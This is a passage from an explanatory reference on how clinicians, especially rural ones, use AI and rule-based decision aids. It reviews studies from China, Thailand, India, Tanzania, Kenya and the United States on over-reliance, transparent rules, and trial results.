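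Even as a ranking, the gap in over-reliance is small enough that it could be due to chance. The agentic model's advantage comes almost entirely from its right answers. Physicians ranked only 5 of those below first, compared with 37 of the right answers from the version without tools. That could easily happen if the two versions were often both right and physicians preferred the one that cited its sources.

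Visible tool use also has drawbacks. Physicians rejected the agentic model's reasoning in 50 cases. In 21 of them, the model reasoned in circles or overthought the case, which made the text slow to read, and in 15 it found evidence but misapplied it. The agentic model was right in only 35% of these difficult, image-based cases. Its answers date from June 2025, and newer models may do better.

### What a small clinic could use

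The easiest measure to adopt is having doctors write down their own diagnosis before they open the software. It needs no data or extra staff, and it can be done on paper. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, it added about a minute per case, or a minute and a half when the researchers excluded physicians who hadn't followed the instructions. For a doctor who sees 25 patients a day, though, a minute each adds up to 25 minutes, so she would probably keep it for the harder cases.

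Other measures require more of a clinic's staff. A 20-hour course takes a doctor away from patients for about two and a half working days, and a clinic with one doctor may have nobody to cover. A vendor can build the withholding mechanism, but somebody has to check that the model's confidence is reliable for local patients. The clinic also needs a clinician who can manage the withheld cases without the model. Xu and colleagues suggest getting a second human opinion when the AI greatly changes a clinician's first assessment, which requires an available colleague.

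The traffic light needs no local staff once a vendor has built it, although the vendor has to pay for three more models to review every case. A local record is the hardest to obtain. A clinic that sees one relevant patient a week would need almost four years to reach 200 patients, and somebody would have to find out what each patient had, including the ones who went home. Clinics could reach 200 sooner by pooling their records, but the combined record would be less specific to each clinic.

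### Errors that remain

These measures do little when the clinician and the model make the same mistake. If the clinician answers before seeing the model's recommendation, the model's agreement reassures her. Withholding the recommendation helps only if the model is unsure. A traffic light helps only if the other models disagree.

Missing information can make several measures fail at once. The woman with chest discomfort had an earlier heart attack that nobody had entered in the record. A model using that record could recommend sending her home with high confidence, and three other models given the same record would probably recommend the same. A doctor who had first written "admit" would see the disagreement but still couldn't tell whether the model's recommendation accounted for the heart attack.

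It is also unclear how well these measures would work in daily use. The experiments by Everett, Jabbour, Qazi, Xu and their colleagues gave each clinician at most twelve written cases, so they can't show whether clinicians would still think during a required pause, or look twice at a red light, after several months.

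## What does rural work change about using a decision aid?

Rural clinicians have a harder time checking whether a model's recommendation is right, and sometimes they can't act on a correct one. A city doctor who doubts a model can order a scan or ask a cardiologist. Susanto, Lyell and colleagues (2026) report in *Designing AI tools to advance health equity* that clinicians in poorer settings have few tests to confirm a diagnosis and rely on their own experience or a colleague's opinion. A clinician who works alone may have only her own experience to judge the recommendation by.

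Researchers have mostly studied decision aids outside rural settings. Susanto and colleagues cite a review in which 91% of the studies evaluating AI in clinical settings took place in secondary or tertiary care, and all of them in high-income countries. The rural evidence comes largely from interviews and observation, which can show why staff use or ignore a tool but not how often they follow wrong advice.

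### Small hospitals and village clinics

A small American hospital usually has doctors, a laboratory and electronic records but lacks specialists. It can transfer patients it cannot treat. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Rural Spine Care* (Soin, Odonkor and colleagues, 2026) reports that 80% of US counties have no neurosurgeon. It also describes incomplete records, imaging equipment of uneven quality, computer systems that don't exchange data easily, and limited technical support.

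A village clinic in a poorer country may have no electronic record and only basic tests. The person using the software may be a nurse, or a community health worker with a few weeks of training. Susanto and colleagues note that staff in these countries mostly open decision support on their own phones, and recommend software that works offline. They also show that good advice can be useless there, giving the example of a tool that tells two kinds of stroke apart so that dispatchers can prioritise air ambulances, which does little for a region without helicopters.

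An American doctor who distrusts a model can phone a larger hospital or send the patient there, but a health worker who distrusts an app may have only her own, less trained judgement to rely on. She is also less able to recognise a patient for whom the app is likely to fail.

### Missing data and long transfers

In the earlier example, the doctor was right about 80% of patients and the model about 90%, but the model's accuracy fell to 70% when an important entry was missing. Suppose that entry is missing for 10% of patients at a city hospital and 80% at a rural clinic. The model then averages 88% in the city and 74% at the clinic. A doctor who can't tell which records are incomplete should side with the model in the city and with her own judgment at the clinic. But the rural doctor may be less accurate too, because the missing information would have helped her.

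Distance changes how much harm each mistake does. In the earlier example, sending home a patient who needed a bed did ten times as much harm as admitting one who didn't, so the doctor admitted anyone with more than a 9% chance of needing one. If the nearest bed is three hours away, and an unnecessary transfer does three times as much harm as an unnecessary admission nearby, the threshold rises to 3 in 13, or 23%. The patient's chance of needing a bed was about 16% when the model advised discharge, the doctor disagreed and the entry was missing. That is high enough to justify a local bed but not the transfer.

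But a patient who gets worse at home is also three hours from help. If that triples the harm of a wrong discharge too, the threshold returns to 9%. An "admit" or "discharge" recommendation tuned for a city hospital won't reflect either change, so a rural doctor may be right to override it even when the model has estimated the risk correctly.

Transfers also make it harder for clinicians to learn when to trust a model. Unless the receiving hospital reports back, the doctor who sent the patient never finds out whether she or the model was right.

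### "Brilliant Doctor" in six clinics near Beijing

In early 2019, the 18 first-tier clinics of Pinggu, a rural part of Beijing, began using an AI system called Brilliant Doctor. First-tier clinics are the lowest level of the Chinese health system, and rural patients must visit one before going to a larger hospital. For *"Brilliant AI Doctor" in Rural China*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021) spent ten days observing clinicians at six of the clinics and interviewed 22 of them, about six months after the clinics began using the system. The researchers had no connection with the company or with the agency that deployed the system.

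The software opened in a window beside the patient's electronic record. It listed possible diagnoses, each with a confidence score, and suggested tests and treatments. For one patient, it scored a heart attack at 54.44% and gastritis at 2.69%. It highlighted the symptoms it had recognised in the record, but clinicians couldn't see how it had weighed them.

A clinician could type her notes as usual and watch the suggestions update, or click through about 50 questions on topics such as symptoms, medical history and diet. The questions followed a textbook consultation and took at least ten minutes, but visits lasted only two to four. A doctor typically saw 75 patients a day, often with several in the room at once. Spending ten minutes on each would have taken twelve and a half hours.

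Staff avoided the question route because it took time and because clinicians disliked having software direct their reasoning. One physician tried the questions a couple of times and gave up, partly because they covered things he would not normally ask, such as whether the patient was married.

Typing was faster, but it gave the model less information. Doctors didn't have time to ask for a full history, and the software had no link to the laboratory's system, so it could lack test results too. Doctors had usually decided on a diagnosis by the time they had typed the symptoms, so they saw the advice after reaching their own answer, as did the dermatologists who rarely changed theirs.

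Several clinicians said they used the software's suggestions to check their own diagnoses, and one felt more confident when the two matched. A match may be weaker evidence than it seems, because if a doctor suspects gastritis and enters only the symptoms that fit it, the software is likely to suggest gastritis. A mismatch would be more informative, and clinicians said they investigated when the suggestions differed from their diagnoses.

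The system also recommended tests that the clinics could not perform. One doctor described an older patient with a history of bronchitis who had become short of breath after flu. The doctor suspected pneumonia or emphysema and agreed that the man needed a CT scan, but the clinic could do only basic tests such as blood tests, urine tests and ECGs. He would refer such a patient to a larger hospital. The software's log might show a recommended scan that nobody ordered, which would look like an override even though the doctor agreed with the advice.

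The software's medicine suggestions had similar problems because it had no data on what the pharmacy had in stock or what the patient could afford. Doctors therefore kept handwritten lists of the medicines available that week. They can reject this kind of bad advice fairly easily because they know exactly which fact the software lacks, but they have no such list to consult when the diagnosis itself is wrong.

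Warnings about medicines were harder to judge. Some were marked "proceed with caution" and others "forbidden", but with too little information for clinicians to know the reason or how serious the danger was. A doctor who sees only that a drug is forbidden has to look up the reason or guess, even if the warning is about pregnancy and her patient is a 70-year-old man. When there were many warnings, clinicians didn't read them through. Staff often looked up medicines in the software's medical search engine, but one doctor discovered that its dosing advice for a prostate drug was incomplete only after checking the description at the pharmacy.

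Most participants reported very little training, and one said there had been no sessions or materials. Some used the software to view similar cases from leading hospitals and learn about diseases they rarely saw, but others didn't know it had this feature.

Wang and colleagues interviewed 22 people but report that 18 of 20 participants thought the system already supported their work. Clinicians valued its reminders of diagnoses they might not have considered and its alerts about drugs that shouldn't be combined. They rarely used the system, however. They could have found it helpful but seldom needed it, because about 80% of patients came only for a repeat prescription or a referral. That would leave roughly 15 of a doctor's 75 daily patients for whom a second opinion might help. Clinic managers helped recruit the participants, which could have encouraged polite answers, but the staff criticised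 the software freely.

The algorithm is now old, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it may not have been advanced even at the time. They suggest using speech recognition to fill in the record while the doctor and patient talk. This could give a newer model more information without slowing the doctor down, but the clinic would still have no CT scanner.

### Nurses in Thai eye-screening clinics

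In Thailand, nurses photographed the retinas of people with diabetes to find those at risk of losing their sight. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics that used Google's software to read the photographs.

Without the software, nurses depended on eye specialists who mostly worked elsewhere. They emailed normal-looking images in batches covering several weeks and typically heard back one to two weeks later. Some sent worrying images by instant message, but answers still usually took days. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that the longest wait was ten weeks and that the software was designed to give a result in ten minutes.

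Most of the nurses felt able to tell whether a retina looked abnormal, but they didn't know how to grade the disease. One told Beede and colleagues, "I know if it's not normal, but I don't know what to call it." She could reasonably have questioned a result of "no disease" if she saw something wrong in the photograph, but she would have had no basis for disagreeing if the software graded severe disease as moderate. Some nurses hoped to learn grading from the results, or to use them to help convince doctors who dismissed their readings.

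*Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that the software rejected more than a fifth of the images, giving no reading, because their quality was too low. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which frustrated nurses who could see no sign of disease.

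Rejecting a blurred image withholds uncertain advice. The American clinicians made the decision themselves when a model deferred to them, but these nurses couldn't, so the patient had to travel. Letting nurses override the rejection would have saved some journeys, at the risk of missing disease hidden by the blur. Better lighting would have reduced rejections without that risk.

The software also had to upload each image over the internet. A nurse said that one clinic with a slow connection screened only ten patients in the first two hours, although people had been waiting since six in the morning. Even when a tool is accurate, slowness can force staff to choose between waiting for its advice and seeing more patients.

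A larger Thai study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, analysed 7,651 patients screened between December 2018 and March 2020. The system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease. Regional retina specialists also reviewed every image as a safety measure, so the study doesn't show how patients would fare if a nurse had to catch the system's errors alone.

### Community health workers in rural India

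Community health workers in India visit families at home, give advice and basic care, and refer people to clinics. For *It cannot do all of my work* (2021), Okolo, Kamath and colleagues interviewed 21 of these workers by phone in the state of Uttar Pradesh in 2020. Each had watched a short video in which a health worker scans a sick baby with a phone and an app diagnoses pneumonia. The app was fictional, so the workers' answers are predictions about what they would do.

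The video mentioned that the app sometimes made mistakes, but 17 of the 21 participants said they would trust it. Six said they would believe the app over their own diagnosis if the two conflicted. Yet 15 thought they would know from experience when it was wrong, and only one considered that she might miss an error.

The health workers could do some checks themselves, such as feeling for fever, counting breaths and watching whether the chest drew in, although one admitted that her manual count might be inaccurate. But most described checking by running the app again, often until its diagnosis matched their own.

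That procedure can hide the worker's own mistakes. Suppose a baby has pneumonia, the app detects it in 80% of scans, and the worker wrongly thinks the baby is well. A single scan has a 20% chance of giving a result that matches her mistake. If she scans up to three times but stops as soon as a result matches her judgment, the chance rises to 49%, assuming that each scan's errors are independent. If she always took three scans and accepted the majority result, the chance would be about 10%. Repeating the scan helps much less when the app fails because of something about the baby rather than a poor photograph.

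Ten workers said that if a child seemed seriously ill, they would go to the hospital rather than try to fix a malfunctioning app. This is often the safest choice, because the worker doesn't have to know what is wrong with the app. But distance makes the hospital harder to reach, and workers from remote villages said ambulances sometimes came too late.

In a later study, *If it is easy to understand, then it will have value*, Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) gave 35 health workers a mock-up of an app for detecting jaundice in newborns. The workers photographed dolls that the researchers had coloured yellow, and the app displayed a diagnosis chosen in advance, with simplified explanations in the style of LIME and SHAP.

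All of the workers struggled with the explanations. Coloured patches marked the parts of the body that supposedly influenced the prediction, but the workers thought those parts had jaundice. They knew that jaundice affects the whole body, yet they described some parts in the pictures as having more of it than others. When an explanation contradicted what they knew, they began to doubt themselves instead of the app.

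Many workers compared the app to a thermometer, and one said that "a machine can never be wrong." The comparison is understandable, since a thermometer also gives an answer without reasons and is usually right. A worker can check an odd temperature reading by feeling the child's forehead, and an odd answer from the app by looking at the baby's skin. But she can't measure bilirubin, the substance in the blood that turns the skin yellow, so she can do little to check how severe the jaundice is. The study used dolls, which had no true diagnosis, so it can't show how often workers would follow wrong advice about a real baby.

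Explanations are especially important where clinicians can't order more tests, as Susanto and colleagues argue, but these explanations mostly increased trust that was already high. The workers still wanted them, as long as they were made easier to understand or came with training in how to read them.

Researchers have tried other ways to help. *ASHABot* (2024) cites "explorable" explanations, which let health workers compare what they expect an AI to do with what it does, and which reduced over-reliance. The paper also describes a trial in which 35 community health workers used a WhatsApp chatbot that kept a human expert involved, which at least partly addresses the lack of anyone to ask. *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026) still describes health workers as poorly equipped to identify how their AI tools fail. It bases this largely on the two studies by Okolo and colleagues, so it shows that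 the concern persists but adds no new measurement.

### Testing and repairing software without local experts

Models need to be tested on rural patients, but developers often haven't done this. Soin and colleagues found that most spine-care models came from urban settings. Their table of tools lists nine individual studies and reviews, none of which reports external validation, meaning testing on patients from a different source than those used to build the model.

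A small hospital can't easily fill this gap, even if someone on staff is willing, because it sees too few patients. If 25 people come in with a heart attack in a year and the model identifies 23 of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 99%.

Testing for bias is harder still, because the hospital has to divide the same patients into groups. If five of the 25 belong to a local minority and the model identifies four of them, the plausible range for its detection rate in that group runs from 28% to more than 99%. With one year's patients, the hospital could detect a very large failure but couldn't otherwise tell whether the model worked less well for that group than for everyone else.

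Hospitals can pool their results, as long as they report rural patients separately. If a model is right about 90% of urban patients but only 70% of rural patients, and 90% of the pooled patients are urban, its overall accuracy is still 88%. Soin and colleagues propose combining rural and urban data to build better models, then testing those models in rural settings and monitoring them while hospitals use them.

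A village clinic may not be able to start testing a decision aid locally, because it can't establish what was wrong with each patient. The Pinggu clinics could find out only if the larger hospitals sent back diagnoses for the patients the clinics had referred. A printed rule also needs local testing, but its users can at least see which findings it depends on.

Health workers would also need outside help to repair the app. In the first Indian study, eight of the 21 health workers thought their limited technical skills would stop them from using the app if it malfunctioned, and others planned to call the company that made it. Okolo and colleagues doubt that local phone repair shops could fix AI software. A worker will notice if the app doesn't open, but if it keeps working and becomes less accurate, she may have no reason to call anyone.

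## Do transparent rules serve rural staff better than opaque models?

Transparent rules may serve rural staff better, but only if staff handle a rule's mistakes better than a model's. No trial seems to have compared the two in rural clinics. Supporters of rules point out that rural staff have few ways to check advice. They argue that staff can learn a short rule, apply it without a computer, check each step against the patient, and override it for a reason they can state.

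Even if all of that is true, the rule could lead to more errors. A short rule leaves out information that a larger model uses, can go out of date, and may be wrong more often to begin with. The argument therefore holds only if staff also catch enough of the rule's extra mistakes to make up the difference.

### Learning a rule in a small Michigan hospital

Green and Mehr's trial is the best rural evidence that clinicians can learn from a simple decision aid. It took place at a 100-bed hospital in a town of 4,000 people, where trainee family doctors decided, with a senior doctor's approval, whether patients admitted with suspected heart trouble went to coronary care or to an ordinary bed with a heart monitor. In November 1987, Green described the Heart Disease Predictive Instrument to them at a departmental conference. For a year from July 1988, the researchers gave them pocket cards with its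 probabilities every other week and took the cards back for the weeks in between.

The cards made no visible difference. The trainees sent 17 of 30 patients (57%) to coronary care in weeks with the cards and 31 of 59 (53%) in weeks without them. Green and Mehr report an odds ratio of 1.046, where 1 means no effect. With so few patients, the 95% interval is wide (0.36 to 3.0), so the cards could have cut the odds of being sent to coronary care by almost two-thirds or tripled them.

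But coronary care use had already fallen before anyone received a card.

| Period | Patients | Sent to coronary care |
|---|---|---|
| January 1984 to September 1985, before the conference | 108 | 90% |
| January to June 1988, after the conference | 50 | 56% |
| July 1988 to June 1989, cards in alternate weeks | 89 | 54% |
| July to December 1989, after the cards | 45 | 64% |

After adjustment for age, sex and the instrument's score, the odds of coronary care in early 1988 were 0.165 times those in the first period. The trainees don't seem to have achieved this by missing heart attacks, since 13 of the 15 patients who had one during the year of the trial went straight to coronary care.

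More than two years separated the first two periods, and the group of trainees had changed. Private doctors at the same hospital kept using coronary care at about the old rate, which counts against a general change in practice, although Green and Mehr caution that the two groups may not be comparable. The trainees also heard at the conference that they were overusing coronary care, and colleagues often questioned admissions of low-risk patients at later meetings. Some trainees may have changed their habits because of these comments rather than because they had learned which findings matter. Interviews do suggest some learning, since months later the trainees could recall the factors in the instrument but not the probabilities.

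*Making Decisions About Admitting Patients to Coronary Care Units* (Hagen, 1997), an editorial on the trial, points out that the clinicians were few and that the researchers could give them informal feedback for months. A rural hospital with regular staff meetings could provide similar feedback. A health worker alone in a village could memorise a rule just as well, but would have nobody to tell her when she was misapplying it.

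### The decision tree and its retellings

Green and Mehr wanted to know how trainees could match a statistical formula without calculating anything. They worked out how two simple strategies would have performed on the hospital's patients. One was to count how many of the instrument's seven factors were present and choose coronary care if there were more than two. The other, called "take the best", is the three-question tree described at the start of this reference.

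The printed card shows that the tree can send a patient to coronary care while sending one at higher risk to an ordinary bed. The card gives the 58-year-old man with chest pain a 19% probability that his heart muscle is short of blood, and the tree sends him to an ordinary bed. If the 63-year-old woman with the unrecorded heart attack also has a normal ECG, the card gives her 27%, and the tree sends her to coronary care. The tree also sends a man there who has no chest pain and no heart history, and whose only finding is one kind of ST change, although the card gives him just 9%. This happens because the doctor stops at the ECG question and never counts the absence of pain in his favour.

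Oddities like this evidently didn't matter much on average, since both simple strategies performed about as well as the full instrument and the trainees. But the comparison comes from one hospital, whose records for the whole study contained only 59 heart attacks among 292 patients. All of those patients had already been admitted, and the tree was a way to choose between two kinds of bed. Green and Mehr never tested whether it could help a clinic decide who could go home.

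Later accounts make the tree sound better established than it was. Raab and Gigerenzer write that the researchers "developed and implemented" it to replace the instrument, but the 1997 paper doesn't report any patients whose beds were chosen with it. Wegwarth, Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer (2009), in *Smart strategies for doctors and doctors-in-training*, call the tree more accurate than the instrument, but the original paper says it did as well as the instrument. Both accounts also mention a pocket calculator, which would help explain why doctors disliked the instrument, but the trainees in this trial only had to look up a cell in a table.

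The trial therefore supports only the fairly narrow conclusion that trainees who had been taught the important findings, and reminded of them, made decisions about as good as the formula's. We don't know whether they would have done better or worse if they had carried the decision tree.

### A probability printed on the ECG

Colorado researchers later tried a descendant of the same instrument in hospitals with much less support. *Triage and Diagnosis of Chest Pain in Rural Hospitals* (Westfall, Van Vorst and colleagues, 2006) covered ten hospitals of 6 to 40 beds and one clinic. No cardiologist practised in the area, and the nearest major hospital was 50 to 180 miles away. Software in the ECG machine estimated the probability that the patient's heart was short of blood and printed it with the tracing. Each site switched this estimate on and off in alternate months, and 1,861 patients with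 possible heart symptoms came in over ten months.

| | Score off | Score on |
|---|---|---|
| Correct about whether the patient had a heart attack | 86.8% | 89.0% |
| Patients with a heart attack or unstable angina sent home | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| Patients with neither, or other acute ischaemia, sent home | 53.2% | 51.2% |

All of these differences could easily be due to chance. The drop from 5.2% to 3.0%, for example, is a drop from seven patients to three. The two-point gain in accuracy combined a fall in false alarms, from 13.2% of patients to 9.7%, with a rise in missed heart attacks, from none to 1.3%. If a missed heart attack does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, that change would do more harm than good. However, both rates are uncertain because the hospitals often transferred patients before anyone could confirm the diagnosis.

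The doctors had little room to improve, since they sent home only four patients who met the criteria for a heart attack. They may also not have looked at the score. It came on a separate printout, which some doctors didn't see, and staff could bypass it. Nobody recorded when a doctor used it. The trial therefore shows what a hospital can expect from making such a score available, but not what might happen if doctors acted on it.

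It is also a weak test of transparent rules, because the machine did the arithmetic and showed the doctor only a percentage, whereas the earlier version fitted on a card. The training sessions beforehand taught staff to operate the new ECG machines. In both Michigan and Colorado, giving rural doctors a probability changed little, and only teaching them which findings to look for seemed to help.

An older trial of the instrument supports the same conclusion. Corey and Merenstein (1987), in *Applying the Acute Ischemic Heart Disease Predictive Instrument*, found that it stayed accurate in a new setting, but Green and Mehr count their trial among those in which doctors who were free to choose mostly didn't use the tool.

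### Rules that need no equipment

A clinic can use a printed rule during a power cut, but staff still have to collect the findings it requires. The chest-pain tree needs an ECG, and the HEART score needs both an ECG and a troponin test, so neither is much use to a village health worker who has only a thermometer and a watch.

Wegwarth and colleagues describe a rule she could use to decide whether to give a child with pneumonia a macrolide, a type of antibiotic that works against a less common bacterial cause called *Mycoplasma pneumoniae*. The rule is to prescribe one only if the child is over three and has had a fever for more than two days. A parent can answer both questions, and the health worker can remember them without a card. The rule identified 72% of the *Mycoplasma* cases, against 75% for a points score that used the same two facts in more detail.

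The clinician would first need to know that the child had pneumonia, and the rule can't help her with that. This limit is common in short rules, which usually depend on someone having already answered a harder question.

A rule this short can also become harmful without any change in its wording. The researchers developed it partly because bacteria were becoming resistant to macrolides. A study of Pittsburgh schoolchildren had found resistance in 48% of the cultured group A streptococci, the bacteria that cause strep throat. If *Mycoplasma* became widely resistant too, a health worker who followed both steps correctly would give a drug that didn't work. She couldn't learn this from reading the rule. A national programme that noticed the resistance could print new cards, but it would have to get them to every clinic and persuade people to throw away the old ones. A vendor that tracks resistance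 has an advantage here, because it can update a model on every connected phone overnight.

### Strep throat by video

To check a rule against the patient, a clinician looks at the same things the rule uses. One experiment found that clinicians who could do this trusted the rule more but did not use it better.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (Gomez, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 121 American clinicians judged eight patients with sore throats from a short description and a photograph. For four patients, the clinicians saw the modified Centor score, a familiar rule based on age, pus on the tonsils, swollen neck glands, fever and the absence of a cough. For the other four, they saw a prediction from what looked like an AI model, with one of three kinds of supporting information. The situation partly resembles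 rural work, because a clinician on a video call can't take a throat swab, but the cases came from urban emergency departments.

| | Centor score | AI, range over three displays |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, on a seven-point scale | 4.95 | 4.62 to 4.82 |
| Agreement with the advice | 42% | 63% to 76% |
| Strep cases identified | 10% | 60% to 62% |
| Healthy-of-strep patients sent for a test anyway | 30% | 40% to 51% |

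The clinicians said they trusted the Centor score more than the AI, but they agreed with the AI more often. They also ordered more tests for patients without strep when they had the AI's advice, and may have been going along with advice they doubted. Not all of these differences were statistically significant. When the AI showed similar throat images with its prediction, neither trust nor testing differed clearly from those with the Centor score.

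The comparison was unfair to the Centor rule because the AI's display showed "positive" or "negative", while the Centor display showed a likelihood, which was only 11% to 17% for the patients who had strep. A sensible clinician who reads "17%" will answer "negative", and the researchers counted that answer as disagreement with the score. The 10% detection rate is therefore very weak evidence of how well clinicians can use the rule, which doctors normally use to decide whom to test.

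The AI was also a mock-up that was always right, so agreeing with it could only improve a clinician's results. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that wrong advice would have different consequences. Because the AI never gave any, the experiment can't show whether clinicians would catch more errors in a rule they could read.

It also can't show that they trusted the Centor score because they could read it. Medical organisations endorse the score, and most clinicians already know it. A health worker who has never heard of it might trust it no more than they would an app. A fairer test would be to teach people an unfamiliar rule and an unfamiliar model on the same day.

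### Overriding for a stated reason

A doctor who overrides a readable rule can say which part she disagrees with. If she thinks the HEART score gives too little weight to a worrying history, a colleague on the phone can ask about that history. If she overrides an opaque model, she can say only that the answer seems wrong, unless she knows a fact the model lacked.

A clinician who can read a rule may still override it without a good reason. The kidney-function alerts that Nanji and colleagues studied came from rules that doctors could usually read, yet reviewers judged most of the overrides inappropriate. The doctors could have checked the kidney result to see why the alert had appeared, but they may have been busy, tired of alerts, or confident in the usual dose. Printing a rule on a card solves none of these problems, although a clinician who picks up the card has at least chosen to consult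 it.

An opaque model can also give advice that is easy to check. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a clinician in Nairobi who thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and stuffy nose had a cold. Based on her notes, a language model recommended checking his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened, heard a whooshing sound, and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She could check the advice with a stethoscope without knowing how the model worked. A clinician in a village could do the same, but the specialist might be a day's travel away.

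Whether staff can check advice depends partly on what they are advised to do. They can check "Listen to his heart" whatever its source. "Low risk, send home" is hard to check when it comes from a model, and a rule that breaks it into three questions makes it easier.

### How much accuracy does a short rule give up?

Using transparent rules sometimes reduces accuracy very little. Wegwarth and colleagues cite a comparison across medicine, sports and economics in which short decision trees, built from small amounts of data, predicted new cases as well as logistic regression did. They were one percentage point worse than CART, a method that grows larger trees. In another comparison, the "take the best" strategy beat both CART and a neural network on most of 20 problems.

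Complex models can do worse than simple rules because of overfitting. A model with many adjustable parts can fit quirks in the data it was built on, such as those of one hospital's patients in one winter, that won't recur elsewhere. A three-question rule has less capacity to fit them. This matters for rural clinics because most models come from city hospitals. Wegwarth and colleagues point out that the heart instrument might have fitted its original New England patients better than the tree would and still have done worse than the tree on new patients in another city.

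However, their examples favor simple rules. They come from a research group that has long promoted such rules, and from a time when neural networks were small and had little training data. A modern model may train on millions of records, which reduces overfitting but doesn't correct for differences between city and rural patients. The examples also involve only a few facts that somebody has already observed and recorded. No short rule is enough when the evidence is a photograph. The Thai nurses could see that a retina was abnormal but didn't know how to grade it, and they couldn't have learned how from three yes/no questions.

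The gap between transparent rules and opaque models therefore has to be measured for each task. It may be close to zero when staff are choosing between two beds from seven findings. For reading retinas, it is probably so large that staff must choose between using the model and waiting two weeks for a specialist.

Short rules also cover few conditions. A clinic would need separate cards for chest pain, childhood pneumonia and sore throats, and some way to choose among them for a patient who has two of these problems or none. Software can store hundreds of rules and select the right one, but staff can't memorize that many and would again need a charged device.

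### Electronic decision trees in Tanzania

Tanzanian clinics have tested that compromise on a large scale. In *A digital health algorithm to guide antibiotic prescription in pediatric outpatient care* (2024), Tan, Kavishe and colleagues compared 20 primary care facilities that used ePOCT+ with 20 that provided usual care. ePOCT+ is an electronic decision tree that guides health workers step by step through a sick child's consultation. Health workers in the ePOCT+ facilities prescribed antibiotics in 23.2% of consultations, compared with 70.1% in the other facilities, and the children they saw were no more likely to be still unwell or worse after a week.

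That change is far larger than any the chest-pain instruments achieved. But the facilities with the tree also got a blood test for inflammation, a haemoglobin test, a device for measuring oxygen levels, and mentoring for staff. A health worker who withholds an antibiotic because a blood test is reassuring is relying on new evidence as well as a rule. The trial shows that the whole package can work in ordinary primary care, but not that health workers followed the tree because they could read it. Its headline figures also combine all 40 facilities, so they don't isolate the effect in rural ones.

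### From decision trees to a language model in Kenya

Penda Health, a chain of private clinics in Nairobi, has used both kinds of support. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then do a supervised internship, provide most of the care. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, report that Penda built decision trees for some common conditions into its electronic records in 2019 and 2020. Within a year, staff were following national guidelines more than 90% of the time, compared with a national baseline of 40%. The decision trees may not explain the whole difference, because Penda was running other improvement programmes at the same time and its clinics may not have started at the national baseline.

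The decision trees worked for the conditions they covered, but officers still made mistakes in taking histories from, diagnosing and managing patients with other conditions. In 2024 Penda added a language model that gave feedback when a clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits, and often didn't act on its advice when it was correct.

The next version, AI Consult, ran automatically in the background. It used GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, with a summary of Kenyan guidelines in its instructions. It showed green for no concern, yellow for advice the clinician could open, and red for a serious problem the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing. Korom and colleagues, several of whom worked for Penda or OpenAI, compared clinicians with and without the tool over 39,849 visits. Doctors who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment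 errors in the group with the tool. Judging by the paper's other figures, the group without it made a diagnostic error in about a third of visits and a treatment error in more than half.

Some of the improvement may be better note-taking, because the reviewers worked from written notes. The model prompted clinicians to fill in missing details, and a clinician who asked the right question but forgot to record the answer would be rated lower than she deserved. When Penda phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those seen with the model said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those seen without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

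Staff may be able to learn good habits from an opaque model as well as from a transparent rule. Over the study, the share of visits in which the model's first response was red fell from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues think clinicians were learning to avoid the mistakes it flagged, but they could also have learned what to type to keep the screen from turning red.

The clinicians needed a good deal of encouragement to act on the tool's warnings. Sofi reports in *Kenya Study Shows AI Cut Medical Errors but Exposes Deeper Implementation Challenges* that they at first ignored more than 35% of critical warnings, and that managers coached them and tracked the alerts they ignored. Sofi also says reviewers thought two deaths during the study might have been prevented if clinicians had followed the alerts. Visits lasted a median of 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. The doctors near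 Beijing, whose visits lasted two to four minutes, couldn't have used the tool in this form.

### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) reports a 2025 trial of whether AI Consult improved patients' health. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool and followed 9,691 patients for two weeks. Treatment failed for 102 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 (2.0%) whose clinicians didn't. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the uncertainty interval ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher.

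The "23% decrease" in treatment failures that WEMU reported is the statistically adjusted figure. The raw count of failures was slightly higher with the tool, so the apparent benefit depends on the adjustment. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, told WEMU that a study would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, because treatment rarely fails in primary care. However, six Kenyan family doctors who graded the notes judged diagnoses and treatment plans to be better with the tool, which cost four cents a patient.

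The trial found no sign that the model did harm. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a separate review of the earlier version, found that a risk in the clinician's first notes had been completely removed in 8% of the encounters examined. It also found that clinicians adopted harmful and beneficial outputs at different rates, and recommended local safeguards.

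These results are encouraging for rural clinics, but they come from a quite different setting. The randomised trial took place in Nairobi and neighbouring Kiambu county, in a clinic chain with electronic records and its own quality team. Neither study compared the model with Penda's decision trees, so it is unclear which served patients better, even in Nairobi.

Other African research may come closer to rural conditions. *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols* (Kuria, Kamau and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in two Kenyan public facilities of a language model whose advice was tied to the country's written rules for newborn care. This could let a nurse look up the rule behind a recommendation, but the study was an early evaluation, not a randomised trial. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon,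 Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan to record community health workers' consultations in Rwanda and assess what language models could add. The study is observational, so it won't show whether the workers would do better with a model or a card.

### A thousand patients with each kind of advice

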